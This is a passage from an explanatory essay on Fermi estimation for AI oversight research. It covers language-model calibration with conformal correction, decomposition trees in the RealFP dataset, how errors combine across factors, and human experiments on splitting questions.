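| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The benchmark includes only questions whose answers are between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰. A model that gave that whole range every time would never miss and would score 200. At the 99 per cent level, all three models did worse than this, with scores from 238 to 322. Errors in the answer key presumably caused some of the misses, as with the pennies covering Pennsylvania, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of 34 percentage points. These were small, cheap models that had to keep each response under 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), so the results are weak evidence of how well current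 models would do.

The columns on token probabilities use a range built from the probability that GPT-4o-mini assigns to each possible exponent, instead of the range it gives in its answer. At the 90 per cent level, this raised coverage from 63 to 85 per cent, but the interval score got worse because the extra width outweighed the better coverage. Judged by coverage alone, the method would have looked like a clear improvement.

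The conformal correction worked better. It widens the ranges by an amount learned from questions with known answers:

1. The model gives a range for each calibration question.
2. For each one, the researcher records how far the answer lies outside the range. If the answer is inside, this is a negative number, showing how much room there was to spare.
3. The researcher sorts these distances from smallest to largest and picks one near the top of the list. With 500 calibration questions and a 99 per cent target, it is the 496th.
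4. Every new range gets wider by that distance at both ends. If the distance is two orders of magnitude, 10⁹ to 10¹² becomes 10⁷ to 10¹⁴.

With this correction, coverage was close to the target for all the main models, and the average interval score at the 99 per cent level fell by 59 per cent. The method guarantees the target coverage on average, however badly calibrated the model's original ranges are, if the new questions come from the same pool as the calibration questions. That guarantee would not apply if a supervisor calibrated on Science Olympiad questions and then used the method on estimates in a safety assessment. The correction also widens every range equally, so it gives the supervisor no new information about which estimates to recheck first.

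## How a question is split, and how errors in the parts combine

RealFP's solution to the school-water question splits it twice. The water used in a week is the number of days times the water the school uses in a day, and the water used in a day is the number of students times the water each one uses. Written out with its numbers, this gives a decomposition tree:

```
65,016 litres a week
├── 7 days
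└── 9,288 litres a day
    ├── 18 litres per student
    └── 516 students
```

The question at the top is the root question. A sub-question that someone answers without splitting it further is a leaf. The three leaves of this tree are the number of days, the litres per student and the number of students.

Kalyan and colleagues store each tree as a short program that a computer can run. The one for the school does its calculations in five lines:

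| Question | Line of the program | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q0: the school's water in a week | Q0 → Mul(Q1, Q2) | 65,016 |
| Q1: days in the week | Q1 → A1 because F1 | 7 |
| Q2: the school's water in a day | Q2 → Mul(Q3, Q4) | 9,288 |
| Q3: a student's water in a day | Q3 → A2 because F2 | 18 |
| Q4: students in the school | Q4 → A3 because F3 | 516 |

The grammar allows two kinds of statement. Support statements attach a label to a sub-question (Q), a fact (F) or a number (A). For example, F3 is the sentence that a school has 516 students, and A3 is the number 516. Computation statements, like those in the table, give each question its value. They either apply an operator (Add, Sub, Mul or Div) to other questions, or point to a number and the fact that supports it. Those other questions can have operators of their own, so a tree can be any depth. The grammar cannot express a range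 or a degree of confidence.

The computer uses only the operators and the numbers. If someone replaced F2 with an unrelated fact with the same number, the program would still produce 65,016. This is why T5's solution about people airborne over Europe could run and score 0.98 even though it included a fact about stations.

### What each worker would see

Suppose a researcher gives the three leaves to three people who cannot see the root question. The first gets "What is the duration of the week in days?" and correctly answers 7, but that may be the wrong number for a school that is empty at weekends. Sydney Water, whose online calculator rates schools by their water use, asks for meter readings that cover at least Monday to Friday in term time. With five days instead of seven, the school would use 46,440 litres. The mistake was in the question, and the worker could not have known this without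 seeing the root question.

The second worker gets "What is the daily water consumption of a student?" The 18 litres in the answer key is plausible for a school, though Sydney Water's calculator rates 10 to 19 litres as higher than average. But the question doesn't mention school. A worker who included showers and laundry at home might answer 150 litres, and one who thought of drinking water might answer 2. Both answers are sensible, but the final estimate would be 541,800 litres with the first and 7,224 with the second.

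A fourth worker could multiply the litres per student by the number of students. This worker would be the first to see two of the answers together, and might notice that 77,400 litres a day is a lot for a school of 516 students. The intermediate steps of a tree are therefore useful places to check for errors, provided that whoever does the arithmetic also considers whether the result is plausible.

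Details from the root question can also get lost. A collection of Fermi problems on the data-sharing site Hugging Face includes one about the mass of clippings from a lawn that grows 10 centimetres between weekly mowings. Its sub-questions cover the size of the lawn, the number of blades of grass per square foot and the mass of a blade. None of them includes the 10 centimetres, so a worker would probably estimate the mass of a whole blade instead of the part that the mower cuts off. Whoever splits a question for separate workers has to give each sub-question the details needed to answer it.

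### Recursion and alternative splits

To estimate how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest, a worker needs the mountain's volume, which is itself a Fermi problem. Kalyan and colleagues suggest treating the mountain as a cone, so that its volume can be estimated from its height and the radius of its base. A cone 4 kilometres high with a radius of 5 kilometres has a volume of about 105 cubic kilometres. At 10 cubic metres a load, emptying it would take about 10 billion loads.

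The estimated volume depends heavily on where the mountain starts. If a worker measures the height from sea level (8.8 kilometres) and keeps the same slope, the radius is 11 kilometres and the volume is more than ten times as large.

Kalyan and colleagues also split the question another way, multiplying the number of dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Rainier, a volcano near Seattle, by the number of Mount Rainiers that fit in Mount Everest. This could help someone who knows Rainier well. If one person answers both parts and overestimates Rainier's volume by a factor of two, the number of trucks doubles but the number of Rainiers that fit in Everest halves, so the error cancels. If two workers answer the parts separately, each with their own idea of Rainier's size, the errors need not cancel.

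The best split depends on what the solver knows or can look up. The two splits used to estimate American car sales in *Fermi Estimates* gave answers that differed by a factor of about 200. RealFP has only one program per question, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether the annotator chose a good split or whether a worker's different split is better. Kalyan and colleagues suggest collecting several solutions for each question.

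A RealFP program typically has two sub-questions, but 176 of the 928 questions (19 per cent) need a deeper chain, with up to ten sub-questions. The school-water question has four, more than most. The jelly-bean question is more typical, since its solution divides the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean.

### How errors combine in a product

When the answer is a product, its log error is the sum of the log errors of the factors. If one worker's estimate of the litres per student is twice the true value (+0.30) and another's estimate of the number of students is half the true value (−0.30), the errors cancel and the final estimate is right. If both estimates are twice the true value, the final estimate is four times the true value (+0.60).

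To see what happens on average, suppose a product has k factors. The log errors e₁, e₂ and so on average zero, and each has a standard deviation of s, which I will call its spread. A spread of 0.3 means that a typical estimate is off by a factor of two. The correlation between any two of the errors is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance (the square of the spread) of the total error is then the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

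variance of (e₁ + … + eₖ) = ks² + k(k − 1)rs² = ks²(1 + (k − 1)r)

For five factors with a spread of 0.3 and independent errors, this gives a variance of 5 × 0.09 = 0.45. The spread of the product is the square root of that, 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.7. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times as large and the spread is 1.16, or a factor of about 14. The table shows the spread for other numbers of factors:

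| Factors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.22 | 3.00 |

Splitting wins when the spread of the product is smaller than the spread S of a direct guess:

s√(k(1 + (k − 1)r)) < S

Splitting a question into five factors, each estimated with a spread of 0.3, is more accurate than a direct guess with a spread of 1.0 if the correlation between the factors' errors is below about 0.31. At a correlation of 0.5, workers would have to estimate each factor with a spread below 0.26 to do better than the direct guess.

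MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reach similar conditions without this formula. They say that the target should be hard to estimate (a large S in the inequality), that the parts should have relatively smaller errors than the target (a small s), and that the errors should not have strong positive correlations (a small r). The number of factors also matters, because each extra one adds error.

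These conditions failed for one of their questions, which asked how many immigrants the US receives from Argentina each year. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.00 orders of magnitude when people guessed directly and 2.14 when they split the question. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the answer itself, and their errors in the parts were not independent.

Splitting works much better in an example by Sanjoy Mahajan, whose 2014 textbook is available from MIT OpenCourseWare. He estimates the land area of the United Kingdom, giving ranges that he thinks have a two-thirds chance of containing the answer. His direct guess is between 10,000 and 10 million square kilometres, which is a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. He then imagines the country as a rectangle and estimates its sides from journey times:

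- The width is 310 kilometres, give or take a factor of 1.3, based on a drive of about three hours.
- The height is 800 kilometres, give or take a factor of 1.2, based on the train from London to Edinburgh and some allowance for the land beyond each city.

Multiplying them gives about 250,000 square kilometres, give or take a factor of 1.37, or a spread of only 0.14. The true area is 243,610 square kilometres. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of splitting, because the top of his direct range is about the size of the United States, and someone who has driven across southern England could have ruled that out. But he didn't use the drive in his direct guess, and splitting gave him a way to use it.

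Some parts are usually more uncertain than others, and the most uncertain part contributes most to the total error. Suppose workers can estimate the litres per student within a factor of three (a spread of 0.48 in log10 units) and the number of students within a factor of two (0.30). If the errors are independent, the total spread is 0.56. Halving the spread for the students lowers the total to 0.50, while halving it for the litres lowers the total to 0.38. A supervisor who can check only one part should therefore check the litres.

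### Why more factors do not shrink the error

Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error grows more slowly than the number of factors. Mahajan gives the example of multiplying ten factors, each known to within a factor of two either way. If the errors are independent, the top of the range for the product is about 80 times the bottom. Multiplying all the lowest values and all the highest values gives a range whose top is about a million times its bottom, because this method assumes every estimate is wrong in the same direction.

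In the table above, the spread of the product more than triples between one factor and ten, even with independent errors. An article on the website Faster Than Normal claims the opposite, that "the variance of the product shrinks as the number of factors increases". The article confuses multiplying estimates of different quantities with averaging estimates of the same quantity. When five people estimate the same number, averaging divides the sum of their log errors by five, so the average has a smaller spread than each estimate. Multiplying estimates adds their log errors without dividing the sum.

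Sempere's *Introduction to Fermi estimates* gives a more careful argument, which he calls a proof sketch. If the logarithm of each factor has mean m and spread s, the logarithm of a product of n such factors has mean nm and spread s√n. The ratio of spread to mean therefore falls toward zero as n grows. He concludes that people should split a problem if this ratio is about the same for all their estimates.

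The algebra is right, but the ratio does not measure the error. It even depends on the units. The base-10 logarithm of 18 litres of water is 1.26 in litres and 4.26 in millilitres, so switching from litres to millilitres cuts the ratio by 70 per cent without making the estimate any more accurate.

Sempere's argument depends on direct guesses getting worse as the answer gets larger. MacGregor and Armstrong found some evidence for this. Across 16 problems from an earlier study, the number of digits in the answer had a correlation of about 0.75 with how much people's estimates varied. Splitting may well help with large numbers for this reason, but adding factors for their own sake would not.

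If an experiment compares five people who each estimate one factor with one person who guesses the whole answer, any improvement could come from splitting the question or from using more people. Averaging five direct guesses gives a fairer comparison. If each guess has a spread of 1.0 and the errors are independent, the geometric mean of the guesses has a spread of 0.45. That is better than the 0.67 the five people would get by estimating one factor each with a spread of 0.3. In practice, direct guesses at the same quantity are likely to share errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the spread of the mean would be 0.77, and splitting would give the smaller spread if the errors in the factors were still independent.

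Forecasters can also combine the two methods. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends getting several estimates where possible, and notes that forecasters can split the same problem in more than one way and reconcile the results.

### When the errors lean the same way

So far we have assumed that the errors average zero. If workers tend to guess too high, the bias accumulates much faster than random error does. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that two factors that are each 20 per cent too high make the product 44 per cent too high. With five such factors, the product would be about 2.5 times the true value, and with ten, about 6 times.

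On the log scale, a bias of b in each of k factors gives a total bias of kb, while the spread from independent random errors grows only with the square root of k. If the bias per factor is 0.1 (about 26 per cent too high) and the random spread per factor is 0.3, the total bias is smaller than the total random spread until there are nine factors, when both are 0.9, and larger after that. Averaging the answers of more workers would reduce the random part but not a bias they all share.

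Forecasters have a similar debate about multiplying probabilities. Someone might estimate the chance of an event by listing the steps it requires and multiplying the probability of each step, given the ones before it. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites three critics who argue that this method reliably gives answers that are too low. To see how that could happen, suppose six steps each have a true probability of 90 per cent, so the event has a 53 per cent chance. A forecaster who puts each step at 80 per cent would get 26 per cent, although none of the six estimates looks unreasonable.

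Giving the leaves to different people can remove the errors that come from one person's habits, but not the misconceptions they all share. Copies of the same language model may share even more misconceptions. RealFP's supporting facts provide reference values for many leaves, so researchers could measure the spread, bias and correlation of workers' errors instead of assuming them, although some of those facts are wrong.

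### Sums and differences

Estimation errors do less damage in a sum than in a product. Suppose a school's water use is the sum of five equal amounts, for toilets, taps, kitchens, cleaning and the garden, and each estimate is typically off by 20 per cent. If the errors are independent, adding the estimates shrinks the typical relative error to about 9 per cent. Even if all five estimates are 20 per cent too high, the total is only 20 per cent too high, whereas a product of five such factors would be about 150 per cent too high.

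The appendix to Linnemann and Azhar's paper has a general formula that covers both cases when the errors are small:

variance of the answer ≈ Σ cᵢ²σᵢ² + Σ cᵢcⱼσᵢⱼ

Here σᵢ² is the variance of part i, and cᵢ is how much the answer changes when that part changes by one unit. The second sum contains the covariances σᵢⱼ of all pairs of different parts. In a sum, every c is 1. In a product, c depends on the other factors, but taking logarithms first makes c equal to 1 for each factor that appears once. The formula is then exact even for large errors, which is useful for Fermi problems. A factor that appears twice has a c of 2 on the log scale. For example, if Mount Everest is treated as a cone, its radius is squared in the volume formula, so overestimating the radius by a factor of two makes the volume four times too large.

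Subtraction can greatly magnify relative errors. If 100,000 people move to a city in a year and 95,000 leave, the population grows by 5,000. Overestimating the arrivals by 5 per cent doubles this answer, and underestimating them by 5 per cent gives zero, for which the log error is undefined. Here, a direct guess at the growth could easily be better.

### Why guessing the parts can work at all

Every factor adds error, so it is not obvious why several guesses should be better than one. Linnemann and Azhar answer this by explaining what makes a guess good. They describe guessing as a trade-off between accuracy (how probable the guesser thinks the guess is) and specificity (how many possible answers it rules out). If the question is how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, "between 10 and 10,000" is safe but not very specific, while "exactly 100" is very specific but probably wrong. They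 call a guess permissible if no other guess is at least as good in both respects and better in one.

People who keep the same beliefs can only trade one quality for the other. To do better overall, they need to concentrate their probability on fewer answers. Linnemann and Azhar argue that splitting a problem can achieve this, and illustrate it with the piano tuners:

1. Chicago has about 3 million people. With four people per household, that makes 750,000 households.
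2. If one household in 50 has a piano, there are 15,000 pianos. Tuning each of them three times a year takes 45,000 tunings.
3. A tuner who does three tunings a day for 150 days a year does 450, so the city needs 100 tuners.

Even if this answer could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the range would be 10 to 1,000, narrower than the original 10 to 10,000.

Linnemann and Azhar give two reasons why the parts may be easier to guess. The solver can draw on similar cases. For example, estimating household size in Chicago requires very little knowledge of Chicago. The solver can also build up from something familiar, as with the moving boxes in the penguin problem.

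Splitting a question helps only if the combined uncertainty of the parts is lower than the uncertainty of a direct guess. Combining the uncertainties is simplest when the parts are independent, but they may not be. For example, large cities attract young people without children, which links household size to population. Linnemann and Azhar think solvers can ignore such a link when it is small compared with the accuracy they need.

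Solvers also need to know when to stop splitting. Linnemann and Azhar suggest that a successful solver senses, perhaps subconsciously, when more sub-questions would only add uncertainty. The formula for products implies that replacing a leaf with two independent factors helps only if their combined spread is smaller than the leaf's. For example, a solver might know the number of students in a school only to within a factor of 2, but know the number of classes to within a factor of 1.5 and the number of students per class to within a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the last two estimates gives the number of students to within a factor of about 1.6, so the extra split is worthwhile.

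Linnemann and Azhar's account explains how splitting a question can make a person's beliefs more precise, but not whether those beliefs become more accurate in the ordinary sense. They measure accuracy by the guesser's own probabilities, so someone who became confident in a wrong answer would count as having a better guess, whereas an overseer needs the estimate to be closer to the truth.

### Errors in the tree itself

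The error formula also assumes that correct leaves would give the correct answer, which is false if the tree leaves out a factor or includes a wrong one. The piano tuner calculation counts pianos in homes but not those in schools, churches and concert halls. If these account for half of all tunings, the calculation would give half the correct number of tuners even with perfect values for every leaf. Neither better workers nor averaging the answers of a hundred people who used the same tree would correct this error. A range calculated from the workers' uncertainty about the leaves would also be too narrow, because it would leave out the uncertainty about the tree.

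Splitting the question in a second way can expose such mistakes. If the two answers differ by much more than their spreads explain, at least one of the trees or its leaves is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because both trees may omit the same thing. For example, the two ways of estimating the number of dump truck loads for Mount Everest both compare a mountain's volume with a truck's. Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so both would underestimate the number of loads by a factor of about 1.5.

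## Experiments on whether splitting helps people

The error formula shows when splitting should be more accurate than a direct guess, but not how large people's errors are in practice. Researchers began measuring those errors in the 1970s, usually calling the splitting "decomposition". In the standard experiment, one group guesses the answer directly and another estimates the parts.

Most of these experiments report an error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the correct answer divided by the smaller. If the answer is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. A ratio of 10 is an error of one order of magnitude.

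### The first experiments

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) tested 151 students at the Wharton business school. About half of each class guessed directly, and the rest answered sub-questions. One problem was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Its sub-questions covered the population, family size, the percentage of families that had cameras, the percentage of those that had Polaroids, the number of packs each owner used and the percentage of packs that were colour. The people who wrote the sub-questions did not yet know the correct answers, so they could not choose a split to fit them.

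The table shows the median error ratios, with the direct guess first and the split estimate second:

| Question | Correct answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US families | 57 million | – | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
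| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | – | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting did better in 11 of the 13 comparisons, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. It helped most on the questions that students found hardest, largely by preventing huge errors. On the tobacco question, 64 per cent of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of split estimates.

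The size of the benefit is much less certain. On the tobacco question, splitting reduced the median error by a factor of 49 in the first group but only 1.6 in the third. Each figure comes from about 25 students, and the third group had clearer wording and instructions to use the full 15 minutes. The third group's direct guesses were about twice as good as the second group's on the three hardest questions, so some of the benefit of splitting may come from making people think for longer.

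In the contest question, one part was as hard to estimate as the whole. Philadelphia high-school students sent in handwritten postcards, and the school that sent the most won a rock concert. The sub-questions were the city's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of students who took part and the number of cards per participant. The correct answer implies about 13 cards for every resident of the metropolitan area, and so hundreds per participant, which few people would guess. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the original article misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, and that other papers repeated this without question. Dividing that figure by the population would have exposed the mistake, because the result is more than 10,000 cards per resident.

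MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, asked 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ, and gave five groups different amounts of help:

1. The first group received all the parts and instructions for combining them.
2. The second received the same parts but had to decide how to use them.
3. The third listed relevant factors of their own and estimated each one.
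4. The fourth only listed factors.
5. The fifth had no help.

Estimates were generally more accurate, and agreed more with each other, the more structure people received. But the researchers had written the splits themselves, and they warn that this limits how far the result applies to practical estimation, where estimators have to devise their own.

### Large numbers that people do not know

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps mainly with large, unfamiliar numbers, because these confuse people and splitting a problem can let them avoid such numbers. They first re-examined the two earlier studies. They called a number extreme if it had more than seven digits (at least 10 million).

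They measured uncertainty in the 1988 study by the interquartile range of the direct guesses, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles on a log scale. They counted a range of at least 1.75 as high uncertainty and a range of at most 1.3 as low. They say these cutoffs correspond to ratios of 5.6 and 2 between the percentiles, but 10^1.75 is 56 and 10^1.3 is 20, so one set of figures must be wrong. For the 1975 questions, they used rankings of how confident people were of answering accurately.

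| Problems | Number | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 study, extreme and uncertain | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| 1975 study, extreme and uncertain | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 1988 study, neither | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1975 study, not extreme | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Splitting helped on all nine extreme and uncertain problems and made little difference overall on the six in the other category. The remaining six of the 21 original problems fit neither category. For example, the number of US families is extreme but fairly well known. MacGregor and Armstrong chose the seven-digit cutoff partly because it divided the existing problems roughly equally, so this reanalysis is weaker evidence than a new experiment.

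MacGregor and Armstrong then ran new experiments with ten problems. The 280 participants, who had answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper, made 1,078 estimates. The researchers assigned them at random to guess directly or to use a split the researchers had written. This time, extreme meant seven or more digits. The direct guesses for all six extreme problems were also uncertain, with at least a factor of ten between the upper and lower quartiles.

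| Problem (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
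| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat, world, per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting gave better estimates for five of the six extreme problems, and the improvement was statistically significant for the area, the car accidents and the wheat. For the four smaller numbers, splitting significantly improved the estimate for the coin but made the estimate of Argentine immigrants almost ten times worse.

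MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on extreme problems as about 20-fold, which overstates it. They subtracted one error ratio from the other for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78. Dividing the ratios instead gives an average improvement of about 4.7-fold (the geometric mean). By the same measure, splitting roughly doubled the error on the four smaller numbers.

The two problems where splitting did most harm had something in common. Their splits included the US population, so people had to get from about 250 million down to a few thousand. Argentine immigrants are about one in 90,000 of the population, and a fraction that small is probably as hard to imagine as a very large number. A quarter of the split estimates for this problem were above about 550,000. The population itself was not the main difficulty, as the median estimate of it was off by less than a factor of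 two. (MacGregor and Armstrong date the bank failures to 1993, presumably a misprint for 1933, when about 4,000 American banks failed. If participants saw the same date, their scores on that problem mean little.)

Across the ten problems, only 9.0 per cent of split estimates were within 10 per cent of the correct answer, compared with 10.9 per cent of direct guesses. People who split were slightly less overconfident. They expected 32.6 per cent of their estimates to be that close, while direct guessers expected 38.9 per cent. Splitting therefore looks more useful to an overseer for avoiding wildly wrong answers than for getting precise ones.

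### A test that found no benefit

Burns (2023), in *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law*, asked people the same questions with and without sub-questions. The results did not support his prediction that sub-questions would make the estimates more accurate. Sub-questions also did not bring the estimates closer to Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of numbers where about 30 per cent begin with a 1, although people's estimates generally fitted the law well.

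This conflicts with the idea that splitting is a generally reliable aid, but not with MacGregor and Armstrong's narrower claim, since they found that it helped on some questions and did harm on others. The decomposition experiments had tested questions very similar to Fermi problems, although Burns writes that nobody had studied the effectiveness of Fermi problems empirically before. Such tests are uncommon. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review that found only a few comparisons between people who split a forecast and people who judged it whole. The same review cites Goodwin and Wright's argument that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people out.

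### People who make their own splits

People might do worse when they have to devise the split themselves than when they are given a good one. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on two of their problems, with 11 students who made their own split and 11 who used the prepared one. The students who made their own did worse on both problems, but the differences were not significant with so few people.

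People can do well with their own splits, though. In *Dual process in large number estimation under uncertainty*, Matsumuro, Miwa and colleagues (2014) asked 20 Japanese undergraduates to estimate five quantities, such as the number of dogs kept in Japan. The students first guessed within ten seconds, then worked on paper for as long as they liked while thinking aloud. All of them came up with their own sub-questions, and the average log error fell on all five problems, although the evidence was borderline for two. Because the students also had more time for their second estimates, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from splitting.

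In their second experiment, 84 undergraduates estimated parts that the researchers had chosen. Some saw related parts together, in an order that led step by step to the answer. Others saw unrelated parts in a jumbled order, with or without a record of their earlier estimates. Estimates improved after the first batch of parts, but the conditions did not differ significantly. Some of the benefit of splitting may therefore come from bringing relevant facts to mind, whether or not people combine them in an orderly calculation.

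Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, also found a benefit from recalling related facts. Their 285 participants estimated properties of animals, such as lifespan, and later estimated them again. Before the second estimate, some had to think of two similar animals, while others were told to consider why they might have been wrong. Averaging the two estimates improved on the first one more for those who thought of similar animals. Recalling similar animals is a much looser strategy than multiplying parts, so this result provides little evidence about splitting itself.

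An overseer is more likely to check someone else's answer than to estimate from scratch. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to evaluate a given answer by writing their own splits. The participants learned to write complete and useful splits, but wrong facts about the parts could seriously bias their estimates. An overseer who splits a problem well but gets a figure wrong could therefore reject a correct answer.

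### Splitting in groups

Three studies at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires tested whether groups estimate better when they split a problem together. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) call this method Collective Fermi Estimation. All three used the same eight questions, such as how many episodes of *Friends* there are (236) and how many steps are in the staircase inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires (206).

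In the first study, 500 people answered the eight questions alone. They then formed 125 groups of four, and each group discussed four of the questions in a chatroom for five minutes each. Nobody told them how to reach agreement. The researchers measured each error relative to how widely people's answers to that question varied. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on this scale, while averaging the members' initial answers would have given 1.18.

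Ten raters then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on how much the group split the problem and how much it combined its initial guesses. Of 325 conversations, 224 scored higher for splitting than for combining guesses. Members of these groups had been no more accurate than the others beforehand, but their agreed answers were more accurate, with an effect size of 0.37 standard deviations. The correlation between the splitting score and the error was only −0.20, so splitting accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in error. The study also could not rule out that some other feature of these discussions made the answers more accurate.

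In the second study, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested this by giving 60 groups (240 people) one of two instructions. Half of the groups watched a short video telling them to divide the problem into smaller estimates and recalculate the answer. The other half watched a video telling them to share their initial estimates and combine them however they liked. The groups told to split had lower errors (p = 0.04, effect size 0.26). If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer from a splitting group would be more accurate than one from an estimate-sharing group about 57 per cent of the time. Splitting groups also beat 73 per cent of their members' initial estimates, compared with 63 per cent for the other groups.

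This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, a generally admiring commentary, points out that 30 groups in each condition is too few for a well-powered study. An effect of 0.26 would normally be far from significant with so few groups, so the test seems to have treated conversations within the same group as independent, which they are not. On the other hand, the researchers discarded answers very far from the median. If splitting mainly prevents huge errors, as the older experiments suggest, this would have hidden some of its benefit.

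In the third study, all 160 participants received the instruction to split. Half worked in 20 groups of four, and the other half worked alone and typed their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Individual estimates improved by 0.69 standard deviations after group discussion and by 0.28 after working alone.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues think groups gained more because members corrected each other's assumptions. Phrases such as "too much" and "better" were much more common in the groups than among people working alone, and people who had used more of them made smaller errors afterwards. In one conversation about the Obelisk, a correction like this did not help. One member compared the Obelisk to a 20-storey building with 10 steps per floor, which gives 200 steps, close to the correct 206. Another argued for 15 steps per floor, which gives 300, and the group settled on 250.

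The third study had no groups that only shared numbers and no individuals who simply guessed again, so it does not show that splitting in particular works better in groups. Discussion of any kind might have had the same advantage over working alone. In the second study, corrections were about as common in number-sharing groups as in splitting groups. The extra improvement on discussed questions was almost the same in the third study (0.45 on the researchers' scale) as in the first (0.48), where nobody had told the groups to split, though many of them did so anyway.

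### Choosing questions for oversight experiments

These results suggest choosing questions on which direct guesses vary widely and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The number of digits in the answer is a poor guide to which questions to choose, because it depends on the unit. The population of South America has nine digits, but participants in the Buenos Aires studies were asked for it in millions, so the answer on the key was 373. The interquartile range of the direct guesses on a log scale is the same in any unit.

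MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a pretest with 20 people, and asking them how much they know about each topic is an easy way to start. In their experiment, ratings of knowledge agreed almost perfectly with ratings of expected accuracy. But the pretest should also cover the parts each problem is split into, because splitting failed for Argentine immigration even though people rated their knowledge of it the lowest of the six topics they were asked about.

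Researchers should also record who wrote the split. If a researcher provides a good one, the result shows whether people can fill in the parts, but not whether they could have found the parts themselves. The comparison group also needs attention, because people asked for a direct guess can split the question in their heads. Armstrong and colleagues found that few direct guessers wrote down any calculations, but in most conversations in the first Buenos Aires study, people leaned towards splitting without being told to.

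In most of these experiments, people could see the whole problem, which is the biggest gap for research on factored cognition. They could use the whole problem to interpret the parts, and often to adjust an answer that looked wrong. The experiments therefore test whether splitting helps one person or group think, rather than whether it works as a way to combine the work of isolated workers.

The 1975 experiment came closest to isolating the workers. As printed, the split versions of its first four questions gave only the sub-questions and did not ask students to combine their answers. But each student still answered every part of a question, and could probably work out what the parts were for. A stricter test would give each part to a different person. With data like those from 1975, a researcher could start by shuffling the existing answers, for example by multiplying one student's estimate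 of the population by another's estimate of the percentage in school. If the shuffled products were much worse than the originals, this would suggest that each student had been keeping their own estimates consistent, which isolated workers cannot do.

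## The Oxford and Ought study of quick and slow judgments

Alignment researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and at Ought compared what the same people thought after different amounts of time, whereas the experiments on splitting mostly gave different people different instructions. They built a Fermi task for this purpose and collected thousands of answers. Evans and colleagues published the results in 2018 and warned that the data was unlikely to be a good testing ground for the problem they had designed it for.

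### Predicting what someone would conclude

Evans and colleagues wanted AI to predict slow judgments, the conclusions people reach after long thought, research or discussion. One of their examples is a student looking for a good video lecture. A recommendation system trained on clicks and likes learns which lectures look good at first glance. The student would rather have the opinion of someone who has checked the lecturer's sources, but if each check takes five hours, collecting millions of them is impractical. The researchers proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many quick ones, and having an algorithm use the quick ones to help predict the slow ones.

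An AI that could do this might choose its actions by predicting how a person would rate them after careful thought. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a 2017 workshop talk, Evans gives five days as an example of how long the person might think. He expects that an AI trained on signals that are easier to collect, such as quick ratings, could at first do well by the standard of slow judgment but would eventually diverge from it.

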